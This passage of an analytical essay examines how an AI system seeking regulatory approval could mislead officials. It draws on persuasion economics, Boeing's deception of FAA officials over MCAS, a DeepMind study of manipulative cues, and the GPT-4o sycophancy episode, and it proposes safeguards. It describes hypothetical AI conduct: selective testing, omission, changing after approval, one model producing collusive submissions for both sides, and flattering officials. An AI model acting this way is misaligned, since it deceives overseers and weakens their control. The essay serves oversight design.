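He must also report the result honestly. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. Having to report honestly helps the prosecutor in the example, because the judge would have less reason to believe an incriminating result if the prosecutor could invent one. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that an influencer who could freely lie or conceal results would never do better than the one in their model. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* covers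 the cases in between, where the reader cannot tell whether someone has influenced the report.

It also helps the prosecutor to know what the judge believes at the start. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants, and works out which investigations would serve him best with so little information. An AI system that had read every decision an agency had published would probably know more than this prosecutor.

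Finally, the model assumes that only the developer can supply evidence. As Kamenica and Gentzkow point out, a judge who is exactly at her threshold would benefit from even a little more information. Suppose the hospital official has a quick check that rejects a fifth of unsound systems and no sound ones. If the developer does not expect it, the check reduces the number of unsound approvals from 20 to 16 per 100 requests, and the average value to the public rises from 0 to 1.2. But a developer who expects the check can make its own test easier, so that 62.5% of unsound systems pass. The official's check then reduces the share of unsound systems approved to 50%, and the average value returns to zero. An official with a weak check should therefore keep it secret or vary it.

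### When silence counts as bad news

An applicant can also run a proper test and then withhold the result. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses this problem for a salesman who can conceal information from a buyer but cannot misreport it. The paper mentions a regulated firm facing a regulator as another case.

Suppose a safety test gives a score of 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, all equally likely. If the official assumed that a silent applicant had an average score, she would credit it with 60. Applicants with 80 or 100 would then publish their scores. The silent ones would now average 40, so those with 60 would publish too. The remaining average would be 30, so those with 40 would also publish. Only applicants with 20 would stay silent, and the official could infer their score from their silence. Economists call this process unravelling. If the official assumes the worst about anything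 withheld, every applicant does best by disclosing everything that matters.

Unravelling requires that the official can tell when something is missing. Milgrom acknowledges that his model only works if the buyer can verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know." If the hospital official does not know how many tests the developer ran, she cannot tell a hidden failure from a test that never took place. It would help if developers recorded each test in a public register before starting it.

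The official also needs time to read everything. Milgrom finds that when the buyer can take in only a limited number of results, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. If a system passes 50 of 100 tests and the official has time to read ten results, the developer can show her ten passes. If she picked the ten at random, the chance of seeing only passes would be about 1 in 1,700.

People are often not sceptical enough about what they aren't told. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were too trusting about what the senders had left out. Officials often get little such feedback, because years can pass before an approval turns out to be a mistake.

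A judge who assumes the worst about anything left unsaid gains no protection against Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor. The prosecutor withholds nothing, but he never ran the investigation that would have hurt his case. A register of tests has the same limitation, because it shows the official that a test is weak but does not make the test stronger.

A judge can defeat the prosecutor's strategy if she can bind herself in advance. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that if she could commit to acquitting whenever any doubt remained, he would have to run an investigation that fully revealed whether the defendant was guilty. No safety test removes all doubt, but an oversight body can do something similar by specifying the tests itself and refusing any application that lacks them. The rule needs to be binding because an official with a fairly good result in front of her will be tempted to accept it.

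She also has to know which tests to ask for. If nobody on her staff understands the software well enough to draft the list and she asks the AI system to do it, the system again controls the investigation.

### Adding an opponent

An official who cannot design the tests herself may be able to rely on someone who wants the opposite decision. Suppose a defence lawyer can also investigate the 60 defendants whom the prosecutor has incriminated. The lawyer runs a test that proves beyond doubt that one of the 30 guilty defendants is guilty. Only 29 of the remaining 59 (49%) are guilty, so the judge acquits all 59. The prosecutor then has a reason to produce more evidence about them, and the defence has a reason to answer it. If each side can run any test, one side will always gain by revealing more until the judge knows who is guilty.

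*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a different reason for having two sides. If an investigator's reward depends on the decision and he looks for evidence both for and against, his second discovery may cancel out the first and leave the decision where it began, so after the first discovery he has little reason to keep looking. Two advocates who each argue one side do not have this problem.

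Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, explain when an official needs to hear from an applicant's opponents. If she is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the issue and the applicant's interests, scepticism may be enough. If she is not, competition between the parties can solve the problem when their interests are sufficiently opposed, though it does not generally do so. In other settings she needs both competition and scepticism.

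Competition can fail if the opponent lacks access to the right evidence. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, find that competition can increase or decrease how much the parties reveal. It reliably avoids a decrease if each party can, roughly, add whatever evidence the others have left out. A patients' group that can't run the hospital's software can't do this, so an oversight body should give opponents access to the system as well as a chance to speak. Wu and Ye, in *Competition in Persuasion*, report a laboratory experiment in which a single sender used a noisy test and the receiver followed its suggestions, much as the theory predicts. Two competing senders revealed more in total.

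Adversarial hearings apply this idea by letting each side present evidence and challenge the other's. Public comment lets more people take part. Under 5 U.S.C. 553, a US agency that proposes a rule must generally publish a notice and let interested persons submit data, views and arguments. An engineer who notices that the developer tested hardly any old machines can tell the agency. Approvals of individual products often have no comment period.

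Opponents can only answer evidence they know about. In formal agency hearings, 5 U.S.C. 557(d) therefore prohibits *ex parte* communications, which are private contacts about the merits between an interested person outside the agency and the officials deciding the case. An official who receives such a communication must put the written message, or a memorandum of what was said, on the public record. If a party knowingly broke the rule, the agency can require it to show why it should not lose its claim.

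The prohibition does not cover ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking or the many approvals that agencies grant without a formal hearing. It applies to an interested "person" who makes a communication or knowingly causes one. That wording might not cover an AI system that contacted an official on its own initiative, particularly if its developer did not know about the contact.

### When both sides use the same AI system

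Suppose a reviewer has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw in the hospital system. Two reviewers working independently would both miss it only 4% of the time. If both rely on the same AI model, and it makes the same mistake for each of them, the chance that both miss it goes back up to 20%. The official would then see two separate submissions that report no serious flaw, and might reasonably, but wrongly, treat their agreement as confirmation.

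The problem would be worse if the model had an interest in the outcome. Gentzkow and Kamenica compare what parties reveal when they compete with what they would reveal if they colluded. A model that wrote for both sides could produce the collusive result without the human advocates agreeing to anything, for example by leaving the three rejected changes out of both submissions. The opposing side should therefore use a different model, preferably from another developer, and have people examine the original records.

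An opponent who is independent but far less capable may also be of little use. *The War of Information* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2006), a preliminary draft, models two advocates who pay to supply information to a voter. The advocate with lower costs is more likely to win, and raising that advocate's costs benefits the voter. A developer with a capable AI system can produce another hundred pages of analysis for almost nothing, while a patients' group may have to pay an engineer for a month's work. Limits on length and speed, which removed the AI systems' lead over the coached debaters, would raise the developer's costs more than the group's.

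Gul and Pesendorfer also find that the best burden of proof in court favours the advocate with higher costs. For the hospital, this means the restriction should stay in place unless the developer proves its case, even if the patients' group has submitted only two pages.

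## Deception: Boeing and the regulators of the 737 MAX

Unlike the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, who reports everything his investigation finds, Boeing withheld information from the officials who decided how much training pilots would need to fly its 737 MAX. In the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials about a piece of flight-control software. The software later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

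### The software and the training decision

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a rival's new, more fuel-efficient aircraft. The MAX had larger engines than the previous model, the 737 NG, and they changed how it handled. In a high-speed wind-up turn, a sharp corkscrew manoeuvre that passenger flights do not normally make, the plane's nose pitched up. This could have kept the MAX from meeting federal airworthiness standards, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). This software pushed the nose down automatically by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail.

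As first designed, MCAS could act only in such a turn, at about 60% to 80% of the speed of sound. Boeing later extended the range down to 20%, which covers take-off and landing speeds. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle at which it met the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). If that sensor failed, MCAS could force the nose down shortly after take-off when nothing else was wrong.

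At the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, one group of officials decides whether a new aircraft is airworthy, and another, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decides how much extra training pilots of the previous model need, on a scale from Level A to Level E. A pilot could complete Level B in a few hours on a tablet, while Level D generally required a full-flight simulator, which costs millions of dollars. The Aircraft Evaluation Group also publishes a report on the aircraft, and manufacturers must include certain information from it in their manuals.

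Boeing wanted no more than Level B, because airlines that already flew the 737 NG would then save a lot of money by choosing the MAX over a competitor. Boeing estimated that simulator training would have cost $243.6 million. Its chief technical pilot wrote to a colleague in 2014 that he would get the blame if the company lost Level B.

### What the officials were missing

In June 2015, Boeing employees told the Aircraft Evaluation Group that MCAS could act only in a high-speed wind-up turn, which was true of the design at the time. When Boeing later expanded the conditions in which MCAS could act, it told the FAA's airworthiness officials but not the Aircraft Evaluation Group. In August 2016, the group provisionally chose Level B, partly because it still believed the 2015 description. Boeing's chief technical pilot acknowledged in an email that this approval assumed no significant changes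 to the aircraft's systems.

On 15 November 2016, he was flying the MAX in a simulator when MCAS activated at low speed. He messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told the two of them about the change. The colleague was right about the earlier statements, since an honest mistake is not deception. By the account that Boeing admitted, the deception began when the two pilots realised that the officials were mistaken and chose not to correct them.

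Shortly afterwards, the chief technical pilot did not mention the change when an official from the Aircraft Evaluation Group asked him about the simulator flight. On 17 November, the group sent Boeing a draft of its report. Boeing's reply included his proposal to delete a reference to MCAS. He said both sides had agreed to leave it out because it operated outside normal flight conditions. That description had been fair for the original design but was no longer true. He sent the group a reminder in January 2017.

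The group deleted the reference and published its report, which set pilot training at Level B, in July 2017. As a result, the manuals that airlines gave their pilots did not mention MCAS.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A sensor had given false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counteract it. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight. According to House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure staff, a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew never learned of it.

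The Aircraft Evaluation Group discovered how widely MCAS could operate only after this crash. Boeing admitted that the second pilot then continued the deception by telling an official that he had not known either. On 10 March 2019, another faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board, and the United States grounded the MAX three days later.

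### What Boeing admitted and what remains disputed

Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, which here meant dishonestly interfering with the Aircraft Evaluation Group's work. They agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms of their agreement. Boeing accepted responsibility for its employees' conduct and agreed not to contradict the statement of facts.

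The admission did not establish that any individual had committed a crime. Prosecutors charged Mark Forkner, a former chief technical pilot, with deceiving the Aircraft Evaluation Group and defrauding airlines. A federal jury acquitted him of all charges on 23 March 2022, according to a note added to the Justice Department's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*. Forkner was not a party to Boeing's agreement, so its statement of facts is the company's account of what he did, not a finding against him.

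People also disagree about how far up the company the fault went. The Justice Department concluded in 2021 that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it. Fortune (2024) reported that Boeing blamed two low-level employees. The House committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, criticised Boeing's management for a lack of transparency and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight".

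How much the deception contributed to the crashes is also uncertain. In October 2022, a federal court ruled that Boeing's conspiracy had directly harmed relatives of people who died, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. But the Ethiopian Airlines pilots knew about the software and still could not control the aircraft, Fortune reported, so a fuller manual might not have saved them. Simulator practice might have helped more. The FAA's airworthiness officials knew about the wider speed range and approved the aircraft anyway, so deception cannot explain the whole failure.

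The case against the company lasted another four years. In 2024, the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, pay a fine of $243.6 million, spend at least $455 million on compliance and safety, and accept an independent monitor (JURIST, *Boeing will plead guilty to fraud conspiracy in US criminal case*, 2024). A federal judge rejected that deal in December 2024. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a new agreement in principle, under which Boeing would pay and invest more than $1.1 billion, including a further $445 million for the victims' families, and the department would drop the charge. The judge dismissed the case that November, without a trial or a conviction.

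### Why the FAA did not find out

The Aircraft Evaluation Group relied on Boeing's technical pilots to identify and pass on everything relevant. The person who expected to be blamed if Level B was lost therefore controlled much of what the officials knew. The provisional approval depended on there being no significant changes, but the group also relied on Boeing to report any.

A false belief about how a system works also misleads an official about which tests she needs. A test could have exposed the problem with MCAS, since Boeing's own pilot discovered it in a simulator. But an official who believed that MCAS worked only in high-speed turns had little reason to look for it at take-off speeds.

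The FAA already had the missing information. Its airworthiness officials knew about the wider range, but they worked in a different part of the agency under different managers. A single conversation between the two groups might have corrected the mistake. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits the FAA, found that gaps in communication had made certification less effective and that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

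The FAA had also delegated some certification work to Boeing employees, under an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization. The inspector general found that the arrangement did not ensure that these employees were independent enough. The FAA engineers who supervised them also struggled to balance supervision with their own certification work. Delegation left the agency more dependent on Boeing for an understanding of the aircraft, though it does not directly explain the training decision, which the Aircraft Evaluation Group made itself.

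Regulators understandably accept this dependence, because the manufacturer knows its product best. An official who oversees an AI system may depend on it even more. In the hospital example, the system trying to get the restriction lifted also maintains the software and may write the reports the official relies on. It could describe itself accurately in May, change in June, and let her approve the May description in July.

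The officials who deleted the reference to MCAS acted in good faith, so an investigation of their finances or private lives would have found nothing. The evidence was in Boeing's internal emails and chat messages, and prosecutors did not have the chat messages until after the first crash. Prosecutors also complained that the company had frustrated the first six months of their investigation. An AI system that omitted a fact when writing to an official might leave no such evidence, unless its developer kept a record of what information the system had at the time.

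### Safeguards that could have caught it

Independent testing is the most direct remedy, if the regulator chooses the conditions. Suppose an official had tested the MAX at a high angle of attack at three speeds picked at random between Mach 0.2 and 0.8. Two-thirds of that range lay below the speeds Boeing had described to her, so the chance of at least one test falling there would have been 1 − (1/3)³, or about 96%. A few tests under conditions that the applicant calls irrelevant can therefore be very useful.

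A duty of candour would require applicants to disclose important information without being asked. To cover this case, it would also have to require them to correct earlier statements, because Boeing's 2015 briefing was accurate at the time and became misleading only when the design changed. An oversight body could make each approval apply to one version of a system and lapse when the system changes. This would mean frequent renewals for AI systems that are updated every few weeks, so the body would need to decide which changes are large enough to require one.

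Whistleblower channels help when an employee knows about a deception and is willing to report it. Whistleblowers gave House investigators many records, and the Senate Commerce Committee began its own inquiry after others came forward in April 2019. By then both aircraft had crashed. Reporting is difficult partly because an employee has to know what the official believes as well as what is true. The engineers who extended MCAS knew its real range, but they may not have known that the Aircraft Evaluation Group didn't. If regulators circulated the system descriptions they were relying on, engineers could point out the errors. This would work less well if an AI system had done the engineering and no human colleague knew about the change.

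To deter deception, regulators should set fines well above what the deceiver expects to gain, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Boeing's 2021 fine was $243.6 million, exactly what it had estimated simulator training would cost. If a company thinks it has a 50% chance of getting away with a deception, a fine equal to the gain costs it only half the gain on average. Boeing's total bill of $2.5 billion was about ten times the estimated saving, but $2.27 billion of that was compensation to airlines and bereaved families. If no aircraft had crashed, the deception would have cost Boeing far less.

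### What changed at the FAA

Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months and let it fly again after Boeing reduced the power of MCAS. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2022) describes a separate review of the new design, the ways it could fail and the proposed pilot training. The reviewers did some of this work in Boeing's engineering simulator, so they still partly depended on the manufacturer.

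Additional tests of the aircraft were not necessarily independent of Boeing. The Senate Commerce Committee's staff concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. These tests were part of approving the aircraft for a second time, when the FAA had good reason to be careful.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including about any system that moves the flight controls without a command from the pilots. If this duty had existed in 2016, Boeing would have found it much harder to treat MCAS as too minor to mention.

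The inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021, and the FAA accepted all of them. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, quoted the audit's conclusion that "much work remains". In June 2026, the Department of Transportation OIG still listed two recommendations as open. One concerns the rule for adding new technology to existing aircraft models. The other is to keep formal records of the Aircraft Evaluation Group's approvals and flight tests, and to provide fuller written guidance for its reports. The FAA may have made progress on both, but it is discouraging that the second was still incomplete after five years, because it concerns the group that Boeing deceived.

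### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

The Boeing pilot's emails to the FAA were short and technical, and they did not play on anyone's emotions. Tests of manipulation by AI systems often look for something quite different. In the Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues checked the replies of the company's Gemini 3 Pro model for eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
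- maligning other people or groups
- making someone doubt her surroundings
- making someone doubt her own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The researchers consider the use of such cues harmful even when it doesn't change anyone's mind, so they measured how often the model used them, which they call its propensity, separately from how well it persuaded people.

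The participants came from online platforms for paid work, with 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. About a third talked to a model told to manipulate them, about a third talked to a model told not to deceive, and the rest read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards, they could act on their opinion, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

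On public policy, the model used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of its replies when the researchers told it to manipulate, and in 8.8% when they told it not to deceive. Another language model counted the cues, and the researchers had checked its judgements against human ratings. An instruction to be honest was associated with much less manipulation but evidently does not remove it.

The table shows how the conversations compared with reading the cards.

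| Subject | Beliefs | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Both models strengthened and reversed more beliefs | More participants invested bonus money |
| Public policy | Both models strengthened and reversed more beliefs | More participants were willing to sign a petition, with no clear effect on donations |
| Health | The model told to manipulate reversed more beliefs, and the other model strengthened fewer | No clear effect |

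On public policy, the model instructed to manipulate used the cues more than three times as often as the other model but was no more successful. Some cues may even have been counterproductive. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in beliefs, while maligning others and casting doubt on the participant's surroundings were correlated with more. But a model may have turned to fear or guilt because a participant was already resisting.

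The cards in the control group were one-sided, and no group talked to a model that tried to inform people fairly. The experiments therefore show only that a conversation with a model can be more persuasive than a one-sided set of cards.

We can't infer from these results how often a model would succeed with trained officials, because the participants were again members of the public with little to lose. The results also varied so much by subject and country that Akbulut and colleagues warn against assuming they hold elsewhere. Of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries, 22 showed a significant difference. An inspector's training might protect her well, or hardly at all if she has to rely on the applicant for her facts.

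Like the Aircraft Evaluation Group, the participants had little way to check what they were told. The researchers had invented the investment funds, the food supplements and the charities, and they forbade participants in the policy experiments to leave the browser window, to stop them looking up the charities. Most officials can check at least some of what an applicant tells them, and the study did not measure how much that helps.

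Checking for the eight cues would not have flagged the email about MCAS either. The email gave an outdated reason for deleting a few words and contained no threat, false promise or appeal to fear. A more useful experiment for oversight bodies would be to give experienced inspectors a realistic application from which an AI model had left out one important change, let them ask questions and run tests, and count how many noticed the omission.

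## Flattery: the GPT-4o update and studies of corporate leaders

Praise can also influence an official, but it was not among the eight manipulative cues in the Google DeepMind study. The best-documented case of a flattering AI system is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

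### How user approval produced a flatterer

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. It gives the model a prompt, scores the answers the model writes, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

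This was reasonable to try, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

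A hypothetical example shows how a change of weights can do this. Suppose a blunt, correct answer scores 9 for accuracy and 4 for user approval, while a flattering, wrong answer scores 2 for accuracy and 9 for approval. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the blunt answer wins by 8.0 to 3.4. If approval counts for 60%, the flattering answer wins by 6.2 to 6.0, and training makes the model more likely to flatter, even if nobody intended it.

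OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of the ones required for release measured sycophancy. Its safety evaluations mostly tested for harm that a malicious user could do. The company also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial was unlikely to catch the fault, because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped to cause the fault.

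Some expert testers did say that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers instead, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Flattery probably helped this model win approval from the officials who decided whether to release it. They relied on ratings from users who may have been swayed by its praise, so the flattery could have worked without swaying the officials themselves. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a similar problem in training, where a sycophantic model can exploit quirks in its human evaluators to seem better without improving.

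### What agreement does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

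The Decoder describes one of the study's questions, in which the writer asked whether it was acceptable to hang rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

The models also endorsed 47% of statements about potentially harmful actions. The statements included a plan to copy a supervisor's signature onto some work and submit it. The tests ran between March and August 2025, according to a preprint of the study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). Developers have released many models since then, so the rates may be out of date.

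Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that said they were either right or wrong. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a model for eight rounds. The table shows how much the agreeing replies changed participants' ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with the disagreeing ones.

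| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live conversation about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

About 75% of participants who had received a disagreeing reply apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person in the dispute, compared with 50% of those who had received an agreeing one.

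Agreement also raised trust, but by a smaller amount. In the first and third experiments, participants rated the agreeing model's competence 6% to 8% higher and its integrity 6% to 9% higher. They were also 13% more inclined to use it again.

The system's agreement with participants changed how they judged the dispute, but a friendly tone made no significant difference. Telling a system to write in a dry tone would therefore probably not protect an official.

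These experiments probably overstate the effect of agreement alone. They had no neutral condition, and in the live conversations the researchers instructed the disagreeing model to treat the participant's behaviour as unjustified, whatever had happened. Criticism may have caused some of the difference by making people less sure of themselves. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral comparison hard to design.

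The 2025 preprint *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reported a related effect. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites it as evidence that language models' sycophancy increases users' confidence. An overconfident official may skip the check that would have shown her she was wrong.

### Flattered chief executives

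Chief executives resemble officials more closely than these participants do, since they make important decisions and many people want something from them. Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set up for a Fall*, studied 451 chief executives of US public companies and also surveyed managers and directors who dealt with them. On average, these managers and directors said that in the past year they had exaggerated a compliment about the chief executive's insight into strategy 3.64 times and expressed agreement they did not completely feel 3.31 times.

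The researchers measured overconfidence by comparing each chief executive's rating of his or her own judgement and leadership with the ratings these colleagues gave in the survey. Chief executives who received more flattery tended to overrate themselves more. When their companies were doing worse than competitors, overconfident chief executives were less likely to change strategy over the next two years. The researchers measured strategic change by how the company spent its money, how much it borrowed and how many kinds of business it was in. Companies that changed less went on to perform worse.

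Flattery was bad for the chief executives as well. At poorly performing companies, an increase of one standard deviation in flattery was associated with a 64% higher likelihood of dismissal.

Park and colleagues asked how often chief executives heard negative information from colleagues about performance, competitors and the company's strategy, and found no significant correlation with flattery. They suggest that overconfident leaders blame poor results on the market or on subordinates who carried out the strategy badly. An official could similarly read every failed test in a file and decide that the failures had nothing to do with the system she trusted. Disclosure rules would not help her, because she would already have the facts.

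This was a survey, not an experiment, so something else could explain part of the pattern. The researchers allowed for many other explanations, including the chief executives' narcissism and earlier overconfidence. The correlation between flattery and overconfidence was 0.24, so flattery by itself accounts for about 6% of the variation in overconfidence.

High-status chief executives received the most flattery, especially from people of lower status, who had the most to gain. Kellogg Insight's *Corporate Sweet Talk* (2010) describes Stern and Westphal's finding that corporate leaders who used subtle flattery were more likely to win seats on other companies' boards.

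### How misplaced trust changes a decision

Flattery could change a decision without changing any evidence. In the hospital example, again with invented numbers, the official thinks the request has a 0.6 chance of being sound, and her threshold for approving it is 0.75. The AI system then sends her a report that supports the request.

How much the report should change her view depends on its likelihood ratio. This is the probability that the system would write a favourable report on a sound request, divided by the probability that it would write one on an unsound request. If the system writes favourable reports on 90% of sound requests and 60% of unsound ones, the ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5.

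Before the report, the odds that the request is sound are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. She multiplies them by the likelihood ratio:

1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which is a probability of 2.25/3.25 = 0.69

She refuses. But suppose that months of praise and agreement have led her to believe that the system would support only 30% of unsound requests. She now gives the same report a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3 = 3:

1.5 × 3 = 4.5, which is a probability of 4.5/5.5 = 0.82

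She approves. The real chance that the request is sound is still 0.69, so the public loses 2.3 on average from her approval (a gain of 6.9 minus a loss of 9.2). Every statement in the report may be true, and the compliments may have come months earlier in conversations about something else. An investigator who read only the application would find nothing wrong with it.

The experiments do not show that flattery can double the likelihood ratio. Cheng and colleagues found that trust in the model's competence rose by at most 8% after one conversation. If the ratio also rose by 8%, to 1.62, her estimate would be 0.71 and she would still refuse. An official who started at 0.66 would go from just under the threshold to just over it. These comparisons are rough, because a rating of trust is not a likelihood ratio. Nobody in these experiments used a sycophantic model for months, so we don't know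 whether the effect would grow, level off or fade.

The effects of misplaced trust can also last longer than those of a lie. A false claim that an outside laboratory has repeated the system's tests affects one decision, but if she overrates the system's reports, she may misjudge every request it supports until something makes her reconsider.

### Do people see through flattery?

People easily recognise flattery when someone else receives it, but Park and colleagues cite research showing that they are less suspicious when they receive it themselves. They scrutinise a compliment less than other claims, and they search their memories for past successes that support it. Even an experienced inspector who believes she can tell when someone is flattering her may therefore miss it.

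Skilled flatterers also disguise what they are doing. Some managers present a compliment as a request for advice, or first mention a political party or religious organisation that they and the chief executive both belong to. An AI system could easily ask an official how she would approach a difficult problem and then adopt her answer. Most people would call that consultation, sometimes correctly.

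Cheng and colleagues tested whether knowing the source of a reply protects people. They gave participants identical replies but told some that a person had written them and others that an AI system had. Participants trusted the supposed AI replies less, yet the replies affected their judgement of the dispute just as much. So a label such as "written by AI" would probably not help much here either. A label reading "this system tends to agree with you" might work better, but the experiment did not test one.

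The GPT-4o episode partly supports the objection. OpenAI needed only two days of monitoring to see that something was wrong with the update, so people can notice very obvious flattery. But the people who tried the model before release had liked it. Agreement with an official's opinions is harder to notice than praise, because it looks to her like a correct answer. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the agreeing model as "objective" or "fair".

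The effect of flattery probably also depends on the official's opinion of the AI system. Favourable press coverage of chief executives had no significant effect on strategy once Park et al. controlled for flattery from colleagues. They suggest that executives respect their peers' judgement more than that of journalists. An official who relies on the AI system's technical expertise every day may therefore take its praise more seriously than one who sees it as a tool for filling in forms.

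An AI system could also flatter much more often than people do. The average manager or director exaggerated a compliment about once every three months, but a software agent could agree with an official in every message. Research by Gareth Keeves, Westphal and Michael McDonald, reported by INSEAD Knowledge, found that managers who flattered their chief executive quickly came to resent that person. This drawback for the target might not apply to flattery by AI. A resentful manager may later help investigators, but an oversight body can't count on a software agent to do so.

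Flattery therefore seems to be a weak influence in a single conversation. Few officials would approve something they considered dangerous just because an AI had praised them. Flattery is more worrying when an official deals with the same system every day and many of her decisions are close.

### Which safeguards could help

Gift rules do not cover praise, and an official cannot return praise as they could a gift. Several other safeguards might help, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

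Second opinions have the most support. Park and colleagues found that chief executives changed strategy more if they had sought advice from people who were not their friends, or from people with a different professional background. This is only a correlation, and the study did not test whether such advice cancels the effect of flattery. The board's formal independence was not significantly associated with flattery or strategic change. An oversight body should therefore make sure that its officials consult an outsider, since having independent people available may achieve little by itself.

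In the hospital example, a colleague who had never dealt with the system might give its report a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and arrive at 0.69. The official arrived at 0.82, so they have a reason to ask how reliable the reports are. The colleague should write down her estimate before she hears the official's. The official could also ask a different AI model, but she should not tell it what she thinks. According to The Decoder, even the least sycophantic model in the study endorsed users far more often than people did.

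Developers can test for sycophancy before they release a model, and OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that it was adding such tests. It also promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when user trials looked good. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to consider requiring audits of this kind. Their own measure records only whether a model endorses the user's action, and *Pander Score* (2026) proposes a continuous one.

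An oversight body could run its own test by giving the AI system the same safety file twice, once with a note that the official favours the request and once with a note that she opposes it. If the recommendation changes with the note, the official should give it very little weight. This test would detect a habit of agreeing with people, but it might miss a system that flattered officials only when doing so would help it achieve a goal.

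The evidence for rotating officials is indirect and mixed. Chief executives who had served longer changed strategy somewhat less, but they did not receive significantly more flattery. Rotation would remove an official who trusts a system too much, but her replacement would know less about the system, which could start flattering him on his first day. Deleting what the system has stored about an official might be an easier alternative. OpenAI observed that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened generally.

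None of these studies tested blind review, in which the person who decides has no contact with the applicant. Blind review should work against direct praise, since a reviewer who receives only the evidence never sees the compliments. Hiding the fact that an AI system wrote the application would probably make little difference, given the experiment with labels. Hiding the reviewer's identity from the system would be more useful, because the system could not then tailor its arguments to her opinions. A small agency with only one software specialist would find it difficult to hide who the reviewer is.

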